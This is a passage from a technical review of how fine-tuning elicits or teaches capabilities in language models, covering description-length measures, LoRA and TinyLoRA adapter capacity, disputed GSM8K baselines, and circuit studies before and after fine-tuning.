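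At the other extreme, a single example can be enough to identify the right rule. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to a particular question. The right answer takes 3 bits to encode. After seeing it, the model can identify which rule applies and makes no further errors, so EDL is 3 bits. If the rules also disagree on all other questions, the example saves 3 bits on every later question. This resembles elicitation, with the eight rules standing for things the model can already do.

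Donoway and colleagues go further and write that one yes-or-no label can carry many bits about which rule applies. This can be true of a label to which the model gave very low probability, but the average for a yes-or-no label is at most one bit. Singling out one rule from eight therefore takes three labels, if each label rules out half of the remaining rules.

EDL also depends on how often a skill is useful. A rule that saves 5 bits on 2% of inputs reduces the average loss by only 0.1 bits. A model could therefore acquire a dangerous skill without much change in EDL if the test set covers many subjects and the skill applies to few of them. A test set of only relevant inputs would avoid this problem.

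Another case concerns tasks made up of many separate pieces of knowledge, such as the words of a language. Suppose there are 100 words, each example contains one chosen at random, and learning a word saves 5 bits whenever it appears. In this model, EDL per example is

(500/n) × [1 − (1 + n/100) × e^(−n/100)]

EDL per example is about 0.23 bits after ten examples. The model has learned several words by then, but they rarely appear in the test questions, so it can't yet use most of what it has learned. EDL per example peaks at about 1.5 bits after 179 examples and falls to 0.5 after 1,000, because by then most new examples contain words the model already knows.

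A model usually learns the format of the answers before their content, so EDL per example can also fall at first and rise later. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

### Signs of elicitation and teaching

From this framework and from experiments in a companion paper, they describe three differences between elicitation and teaching.

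| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the training set grows | falls steadily | may rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | small | large |
| EDL per adapter parameter above which the adapter does worse than full fine-tuning | about 0.01–0.1 bits | more than about 1 bit |

Comparing EDL with the improvement matters because a low EDL can also mean that the model learned nothing. For example, a model whose loss stays at 3 bits throughout training has an EDL of zero.

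According to Donoway and colleagues, the companion experiments showed these patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most informative experiment, the researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. Learning the skill beforehand reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two tasks, because the researchers controlled what the model already knew. *Bits That Count*, which uses EDL on a wider range of tasks, reports that for comparable performance, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, often a few bits in a single example.

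These signs still cannot always distinguish an ability the model already had from one it learned quickly. If a model learns a simple new notation from five examples, its total EDL will be small and will probably level off quickly, as it does when fine-tuning elicits an existing ability.

### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter's file size is also a number of bits, but it may have little to do with how much information the adapter contains. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the most information an adapter can store by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so an adapter can make the model better at predicting them only by storing information about those particular sequences.

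LoRA adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were trained. Rank-1 adapters on larger models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and those figures were still rising when training ended. Pretraining did not increase the capacity. An adapter on a network with random weights stored slightly more than one on the pretrained network, provided the researchers also trained a single number that scaled the network's outputs.

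They then trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition. Its file would take up 35 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, the rate Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, and it could memorise about 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 examples raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%, and the adapter then contained only about 193 bits specific to those examples. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy with about 57 such bits. The 193 and 57 bits exclude whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, which is what EDL would count.

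These capacities also make the last row of the table of signs harder to interpret. Adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning on elicitation tasks at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. If they can store at least 2 bits per parameter, they are far from full at that point, so something else must be limiting them. The adapter may be unable to make the required change to the model's computation, or training may fail to find it. Or both kinds of task may need an adapter of some minimum size, and the figure is lower for elicitation only because there is less information to divide by the number of parameters. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for these thresholds is an open question. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a related finding, that training 10 to 100 parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, but this concerns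 the number of parameters rather than the information in them.

Tan and colleagues also put secrets in the training data, such as an invented user's eight-digit identification number. When a number appeared 16 times in the training set, supervised fine-tuning stored an average of 23.8 of its 26.4 bits. This is clearly teaching, since the starting model couldn't have worked out a random number, but the information is a tiny fraction of the 4,358-bit program. It would also add nothing to EDL, because one user's number doesn't help to predict another's. Even an update of a few bits can be very hard to recover once the adapter is gone, because someone without the number would have to try up to 90 million possibilities and would need a way to check them.

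### The cost of finding a short update

All the program lengths are upper bounds, and some are easy to lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that zip compression reduced the size of stored model weights by about 20%, but they left it out of their results because it took up to two more hours each time. They also tried combining a few training examples with a few trained parameters to get shorter programs at the same score, but found none. They could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or their way of combining the two was poor.

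The choice of programming language also affects each program's length, by at most a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for a program of several megabytes but could be a large share of a 545-byte one. The 4,358-bit figure is good evidence that the program is very small, but its exact value means little.

A more serious limitation is that the length of an update doesn't measure how hard it is to find. Suppose a developer trains a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a random 128-bit key. Someone with the key can unlock the skill with a very short program, but guessing the key means searching about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Someone without it might do better to fine-tune the model on a hundred examples, which takes many more bits but much less effort.

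Long programs are also often easy to obtain. The training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for school maths makes a long program because it has 395,000 examples, but other researchers had already written and published them, so anyone can download them in minutes. A small set of expert examples in an obscure field would make a shorter program but might cost far more to produce.

Task complexity also does not account for how long a program takes to run. A few kilobytes of code could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the calculation. Chess is therefore a simple task under the definition even without a model, and a model that plays brilliantly in seconds holds almost no information about it. This is a problem for Vergara-Browne and colleagues' proposal to judge the release of a model's weights by I, the information the model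 holds about an unsafe task. They suggest that if I is low, the release does not make the task easier. But I could be low for any task that exhaustive search could solve in theory, even when the model saves someone centuries of computing.

EDL has a different weakness in that it depends on the training method. In the example above, losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits gave an EDL of 3 bits. With a lower learning rate, the same model might have losses of 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits on the same labels and reach the same final loss of 0.5 after more passes over the data. Its EDL would then be 9 − 2 = 7 bits. So comparisons between models or tasks are fair only if the training method stays fixed. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to reinforcement learning.

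EDL also leaves out computing time, since Alice and Bob can make additional passes over the data without adding any bits. It doesn't include the work of writing the labels either. Donoway and colleagues say that a capability is easier to elicit if it takes less information, when computing power and final performance are equal. Two people trying to recover the same capability may not have equal computing power or reach the same performance.

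## How few parameters an update needs

If a developer changes 13 numbers in a model with over seven billion weights and its score on school maths jumps, the natural conclusion is that the model could already do the maths. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the method must have come from the existing weights.

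The conclusion holds only if the model's score before the update reflects what it could do under ordinary use. An unsuitable prompt or a strict marking scheme can make a competent model look weak. Whatever the model lacked must also be too large to fit into the update, but a short rule such as "write out more of the working" might fit.

### Random directions

Researchers were training networks through a handful of numbers well before they applied the idea to reasoning. We can treat a model's weights as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training as moving that point. Li and colleagues (2018), and later Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) for the fine-tuning of language models, restricted the movement to a few directions:

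θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of trainable numbers. If z has 100 entries, training can move the weights in only 100 directions, though each direction changes many weights at once. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions training needs to reach a chosen share of full training's performance.

A low intrinsic dimension means that good settings of the weights are common near the starting point, since a few random directions would otherwise miss them. But Li and colleagues also found low values for networks that started from random weights, which had no abilities to bring out. Some tasks are simply easy, so the useful comparison for a pretrained model is with a random start on the same task. For school maths, the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues found with random weights was 1.1%.

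*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies a similar restriction to measure elicitation. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap recovered fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. For illustration, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, such a curve passing through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 gives about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, and also when the models could use more computing power to answer.

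Like the program lengths, these counts are upper bounds. The gap is measured from a pretrained model, which may lose many points because it doesn't answer in the required format. Models learn a format from very few examples, so learning it could account for part of the first 50% of the gap. The paper suggests that the relation could distinguish elicitation from teaching. A direct test would be to train the same few parameters on a task whose content the model has never seen and check whether the curve shifts towards larger parameter counts.

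### Thirteen numbers

LoRA can't go nearly as low as 100 parameters. Even at rank 1, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trains about 3 million numbers, because each adapted matrix needs its own B and A. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to one. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

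U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, a standard way to factor a matrix. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ holds the factor by which W scales each input direction. TinyLoRA keeps only the few pairs of directions with the largest factors, two in the main experiments.

Vᵀ reduces an input to two numbers, which measure how far it points along each of the two input directions. The sum in brackets is a 2 × 2 matrix that mixes these numbers, and UΣ turns the result into an output. Each P is a 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers, drawn before training and then frozen. Training changes only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ.

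An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the small mixing matrix directly, so it must train at least one number per adapted matrix. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices in each, which means LoRA-XS would train at least 560 numbers. TinyLoRA can share the same multipliers across many or all matrices. Each matrix still changes differently because each has its own U, Σ and V.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They used GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers to each, for a total of about 90,000 answers. They tried several learning rates for each size of update and kept the best one, averaged over three runs. For comparison, they ran SFT on worked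 solutions.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K after RL | GSM8K after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with RL added about 4 points, while SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. We would expect this if larger models already had more of the skill.

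TinyLoRA takes its directions from the model's own weights, so its 26-byte update is useless without them. A complete program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense would also need the code that rebuilds the directions, but anyone who has the starting model can rebuild them, so this hardly affects how hard it is to recover a capability. Using the model's own directions also strengthens the case for elicitation. At each matrix, the update can respond only to the two input directions that already matter most, and can write only along the two output directions that the matrix already uses most, which leaves very little room for new content. However, the 13 parameters are not comparable with the randomly chosen ones in *Quantifying Elicitation*, because TinyLoRA's directions are a much better starting selection.

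### The score before the update

The 15-point gain is harder to trust because the starting score of 76% looks too low. In a second set of runs, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks. In those runs, they report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of only 3.6 points. The average over the six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

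Even the untrained score of 88.2% seems to come from a different model. Morris and colleagues took their untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports RL runs on ten pretrained models. All six untrained scores match those it gives for the *pretrained* Qwen2.5-7B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the Instruct version 91.6% on GSM8K. The 13-parameter run therefore gained about 0.2 points if it started from the Instruct model, or 3.6 points if it started from the pretrained model and was mislabeled as Instruct.

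Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) independently tested TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token, and with sampling, where it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The pretrained model's accuracy differed greatly between the two methods.

| Measured by | Qwen2.5-7B version | GSM8K before any update |
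|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, first runs | Instruct | 76% |
| Morris and colleagues, second runs | listed as Instruct | 88.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | pretrained, greedy | 88.2% |
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Instruct | 91.6% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Instruct, greedy | 91.7% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Instruct, sampled | 90.9% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | pretrained, greedy | 88.0% |
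| Kulkarni and colleagues | pretrained, sampled | 64.9% |

No other measurement of the Instruct model is close to 76%. The prompt or how strictly the answers were marked may explain the difference. If so, much of the 15-point gain would come from the update correcting for the test conditions.

When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the Instruct model with GRPO, updating between 1 and 16 parameters raised its sampled GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points. They used different training problems from Morris and colleagues' first runs and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so this was not an exact replication. But the lack of a large gain isn't surprising, because the model's earlier post-training had left little for an adapter to unlock. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, that post-training included preference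 tuning on about 150,000 pairs, covering mathematics among other subjects, followed by GRPO.

Training four parameters on MATH problems alone raised the pretrained model's sampled GSM8K score by 8.4 points, and training 16 raised it by 14.8. But with greedy decoding, the four-parameter update lowered the score by 1.1 points. The update evidently made correct answers more common among the samples without improving the answers the model already ranked first. Without any training, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised the model's score by 23 points. This is good evidence of a latent capability, but it comes more from the decoding comparison than from the small number of parameters.

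Kulkarni and colleagues used a two-parameter update to raise the greedy GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, from 41.5% to 68.8%. Before the update, many of the model's answers ended by repeating the same text until they reached the length limit, and part of the gain came from stopping this.

### Why RL needs less room

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between RL and SFT by what an update has to store under each. In SFT, the model has to predict every token of a worked solution, including the author's choice of words and the order of the steps. The data doesn't show which of these details lead to a right answer, so a small adapter uses up its capacity on all of them.

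In RL, the only new information is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four answers to a problem supply at most four bits. The model also writes new answers on each pass, so training repeatedly rewards the features that tend to accompany right answers, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, similarly argues in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that RL supplies too little information to need many parameters. One of its RL experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits, or one per answer. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters and could easily hold that much. The company estimates that when answers are thousands of tokens long, RL absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than SFT does.

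This is a plausible reason for RL to need less capacity than SFT, but it doesn't explain why 13 parameters would be enough. By the same count, the 90,000 answers in Morris and colleagues' first runs could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what 13 numbers can hold at 16 bits each. Most of those bits must have been redundant or unused. How many the task needed depends on what the starting model lacked, which is the question here.

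The comparison also changes both the kind of training and the source of the answers. The RL runs used answers in the model's own style, while the SFT runs used solutions from elsewhere, which may have pulled a well-tuned model towards an unfamiliar way of writing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. The missing experiment is to train the same 13 parameters with SFT on the model's own correct answers. If the score reached 91%, the source of the answers would explain the difference, and the kind of training would matter much less.

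An update with so few parameters may not need ordinary training. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. For updates of one to four parameters, averaged over four model families, this search overtook GRPO's final greedy score after about 2,000 answers, not counting an initial round of trials, while a typical GRPO run generated 101,000. The gains were small, at 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500 by the end of the search. The method's advantage faded at eight parameters, and by 64 GRPO did better. The search needs only problems with checkable answers and a way to run the model with altered weights, so someone who had lost a useful four-parameter adapter could look for a replacement without any worked solutions.

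### Qwen and the other families

TinyLoRA's best results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Among 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trained parameters, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

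Kulkarni and colleagues found a sharper contrast between Qwen and other models. Updates of up to four parameters changed the scores of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points from four parameters and 16.9 from 256, which is about 59% of the 28.5 points it gained from an ordinary LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters.

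Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Its developers removed a training text if it shared a sequence of tokens with a test question that was at least 13 tokens long and at least 60% of the length of the shorter text. This filter catches close copies but could miss reworded problems. Zeng and colleagues add that Qwen2.5's pretraining used synthetic data extensively, and that the pretrained models already followed instructions and checked their own work.

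A model that has already trained on a type of problem has a capability to elicit, so this kind of exposure is consistent with elicitation, but it limits how far the result generalises. If Qwen memorised particular answers, the update has unlocked recall, and the score overstates how well the model would do on new problems. If it learned the methods, the result may hold only for tasks that pretraining covered unusually well. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they leave open whether such small updates would work in science or creative writing.

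The other models may also have had this ability. Early in Kulkarni and colleagues' GRPO runs, Llama 3.1-8B solved only about 3% of the training problems. Its four answers to a problem all earned the same reward in 90% of cases, compared with 97% for DeepSeek-7B. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so those groups provided no training signal. Zeng and colleagues trained all of each model's weights, using simpler prompts for the weaker models and problems matched to each model's ability. Llama 3.1-8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0%. The tiny updates may have failed because the models produced too few correct answers to reinforce, or because TinyLoRA's few directions didn't include a useful one.

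### When a small adapter matches full fine-tuning

Ordinary LoRA adapters are far larger than these and often perform as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. In RL on mathematics, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The main RL tests used a pretrained Llama model because Qwen's maths-heavy pretraining makes it harder to see what RL has added.

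In SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA again performed as well as full fine-tuning. On larger datasets, it matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as it continued to improve but more slowly. This happened earlier at lower ranks. Qualitatively, this is what we would expect if the adapter were running out of room to store information from its training data.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using both training on about 100,000 prompt-answer pairs and continued pretraining on about 20 billion tokens. Thinking Machines cites the paper in saying it is generally agreed that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset is so large that training resembles pretraining.

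Rank 1 being enough for RL doesn't show that the model already had the skill, because a rank-1 adapter could still store a good deal of new material. An adapter with 3 million parameters is over 200,000 times the size of a 13-parameter update. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it could store about 6 million bits.

Shortfalls are just as ambiguous, because several have nothing to do with capacity. Thinking Machines found that large batches of examples hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would make LoRA look worse than it is. The adapter's placement mattered too. An adapter with 0.25 billion parameters on the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than one with 0.24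 billion on the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately.

LoRA and full fine-tuning may also change a model in different ways even when they reach the same benchmark score. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) applied the decomposition that TinyLoRA uses to the weight matrices each method produced, and found very different structures. We cannot determine from the score or the number of trained parameters whether either update relies on computations the starting model already performed.

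## Comparing a model's internal circuits before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning reuses the starting model's computations by checking whether the model does a task with the same components, connected in the same way, before and after fine-tuning. If it does, fine-tuning has probably strengthened or redirected a circuit that was already there. If much of the circuit is new, detaching an adapter removes more of it.

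### How to find a circuit

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block. The numbers these components produce while the model processes a text are called activations. Researchers find out which components matter for a task by swapping activations between two runs and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used this method to study entity tracking, or keeping track of which object is where. Each of their texts describes seven objects in seven lettered boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. If the text says that the apple is in Box F and ends with "Box F contains the", Llama-7B, a pretrained model, should continue with "apple".

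Suppose it gives "apple" a probability of 60%. The researchers also run the model on a second text with different objects and labels. They then repeat the first run, but replace what one head sends to a later component with what the same head sent in the second run. The score for that connection is

(new probability − old probability) / old probability

If the probability of "apple" falls from 60% to 30%, the score is −0.5, and the answer evidently depends on that connection. If the probability barely changes, the connection probably contributes little to the answer.

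Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads with the largest effect on those, and so on. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1%, they were left with 72 of the model's 1,024. To test this circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over many texts, which removes any information about the boxes in the current one. The 72 heads scored 0.66, the same as the full model, while random sets of the same size scored about zero. The circuit is still large, because it also includes all the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the model's weights.

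### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna was fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, Goat on arithmetic with a LoRA adapter, and FLoat on the same arithmetic without LoRA.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
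| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (no LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Guessing at random among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy. The original circuit reaches 89% of Goat's accuracy, but the model already had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, and the heads in the original circuit account for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found about 175 heads in each, including nearly all the heads in the original circuit.

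To see what the heads do, the researchers ran the model on one text, swapped in activations from a second text with a different arrangement of boxes, and recorded which object the model named. In one test, the right answer to the second text was the third object in its list. Swapping in the activations of certain heads made the model name the third object in the *first* text. Those heads therefore carried the object's position in the list, and a later group of heads used it to fetch the object. Each group had the same function in all four models, as did the extra heads in Goat and FLoat.

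Finally, they copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both read the same text. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This shows that the models still represent objects in compatible ways, and it traces the improvement to those heads' output. But that output is close to the answer, which the fine-tuned model has already worked out, so the result doesn't show that Llama could have reached this accuracy on its own.

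Goat is a good example of an adapter that improves an existing ability. It was trained on arithmetic problems, which are very unlikely to have taught the model about objects in boxes. Removing the adapter would restore Llama-7B, with its 72-head circuit intact and its score of 0.66. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied a single task, and that more tasks and models are needed to tell whether the pattern is typical.

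### Wrappers

Nobody can list everything Llama-7B learned in pretraining, so Jain and colleagues used small models whose capabilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, and trained others from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar.

Under their definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right result for a stated kind of input. The definition specifies the kind of input because a capability can be real but limited, as with an 8-bit adder, which can add only 8-bit numbers.

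In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a letter appears in a string, and in some versions nearly all of its training was on the letter *a*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count *b*. They designed many of the fine-tuning strings so that *b* appeared once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. They call a small added step like this a wrapper, because it transforms the result of an existing capability and leaves the capability in place.

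Models that had almost no training in counting *b* before fine-tuning learned the shortcut, and did well on new strings only if they had the same pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons (single units of the network) restored the ability to count *a* and damaged performance on the new task. A linear readout could still recover the number of *a*s. When Jain and colleagues trained such a model to count *a* again, it took about 3,000 steps to reach perfect accuracy, while a model that had learned only to count *b* took 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate. If the original model had enough training in counting both letters, retraining took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

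The results depended on the fine-tuning setup. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change which letters a compiled model attended to. Some models that had been poor at counting *b* also learned to do it properly during fine-tuning, so the same experiments include cases where fine-tuning taught a skill.

Jain and colleagues also tried more natural text, using models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared them with a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the two fine-tuned models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they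 did so in 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Almost all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, since the fine-tuned models reached a low loss within 300 steps and the controls never matched it.

These experiments mostly examine what remains of a capability after fine-tuning suppresses it or builds on it. Later work on relearning examines the same question in larger models. The experiments are good evidence that old capabilities can survive without showing in the model's behavior, but they don't establish that a *gain* from fine-tuning must come from one of these hidden capabilities.

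### When the starting model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier circuit studies had mostly used tasks the pretrained model could already do, or had fine-tuned on general data. They chose five kinds of maths problem that Pythia-1.4B, a small pretrained model, usually got wrong. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction of numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%, on number sequences from 15.7% to 91.5%, and on least common multiples from 18.8% to 91.4%.

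They needed to find a circuit at many points during training, and swapping one activation at a time would have been slow. They instead estimated the effect of every swap from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its error is to each activation. For a connection, the estimate is

effect ≈ |(activation on altered text − activation on original text) · average gradient|

Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of connections with the largest effects and compared circuits at successive checkpoints. Relative to the size of the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Most of the added components were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed very little. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections and forms new circuits, whereas Prakash and colleagues found that it adds components to an existing one.

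Some of that difference comes from how they count. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. If a head loses nine of its ten connections and gains nine others, eighteen connections have changed but no component has. Wang and colleagues report that the circuits from before fine-tuning reproduce the model's behaviour well, but a circuit that accurately reproduces a model with 18% accuracy is mostly reproducing wrong answers.

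Still, the changed connections seem to matter. Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank adapters to the five layers with the most changed connections. Accuracy on addition and subtraction reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random.

Wang and colleagues disagree with Prakash and colleagues less than it seems. We would expect fine-tuning to change a circuit more when the model starts with less skill, and the two models started at different levels. Llama-7B was already well above chance at tracking objects, and it improved after training on something else. Pythia was poor at sums, and Wang and colleagues trained it on thousands of them. Even so, an adapter of rank 2 was enough to raise its addition score to 72.6%, so most of the gain fitted into a small update. We can't tell from the circuits how much of the gain was new skill.

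A new ability can also combine old ones. Wang and colleagues tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which the pretrained model solved 0.9% of the time and the best adapted model solved 67.2% of the time. Of the 100 most important connections for these problems, 69 were also among the top 100 in the combined circuits for the two separate steps. Any two arithmetic circuits will overlap somewhat, and the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 of their top 100 connections.

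### An old representation with a new use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, describe another mixture of old and new. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries a different one, often after writing "Wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was fine-tuned for reasoning by SFT-distillation, backtracks regularly. Its pretrained base model, Llama-3.1-8B, never did in their tests.

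They fed the reasoning model's solutions to both models and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, a range that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. For each model, they then subtracted the average activation over all the sampled sentences to get a steering vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction, and two random directions would give a value near 0).

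Adding the pretrained model's vector to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the pretrained model backtrack. The pretrained model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. Both models may represent a step as doubtful, with only the fine-tuned one having learned to backtrack in response.

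Activating this representation with a prompt or steering vector would not be enough to make the pretrained model backtrack, because fine-tuning added the link between the two. The evidence covers one pair of models and only part of the mechanism. The direction is active in much of the text whether or not the model is about to backtrack, and even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

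### Learning when to use each kind of step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from steps the starting model can already perform. They compared nine "thinking models", which work through a problem at length before answering, with the models they were trained from. Four were trained with RL alone (the Open-Reasoner-Zero family), four by SFT-distillation on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, with SFT followed by RL.

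They first sorted each thinking model's sentences by function. To do this, they averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of only a few of them. They gave each dictionary just 5 to 15 entries, so each entry had to stand for a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. When they retrained one model's autoencoder from different random starts, 93.3% of the entries matched.

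Next they trained a steering vector, which they call a category vector, for each kind of step. They ran the starting model on the thinking model's solutions. Wherever the two models would have produced different tokens, training adjusted the vector for the current kind of step to make the starting model more likely to produce the thinking model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector, and kept the starting model's weights frozen.

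Venhoff and colleagues then built a hybrid that generates an answer one token at a time, running both models on the text so far. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. Otherwise, the autoencoder identifies which kind of step is most active in the thinking model, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the starting model's activations before the starting model generates the token. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the thinking model, the researchers infer that the starting model could already perform the steps and lacked only the ability to select when to use them.

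For the RL-trained models, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average over three maths benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the SFT-distilled models, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500, but including the third benchmark would lower it to about 8.5%. The most informative comparison is between three models that all came from Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the accuracy of the starting model, the hybrid and the thinking model, followed by the share of the gap recovered.

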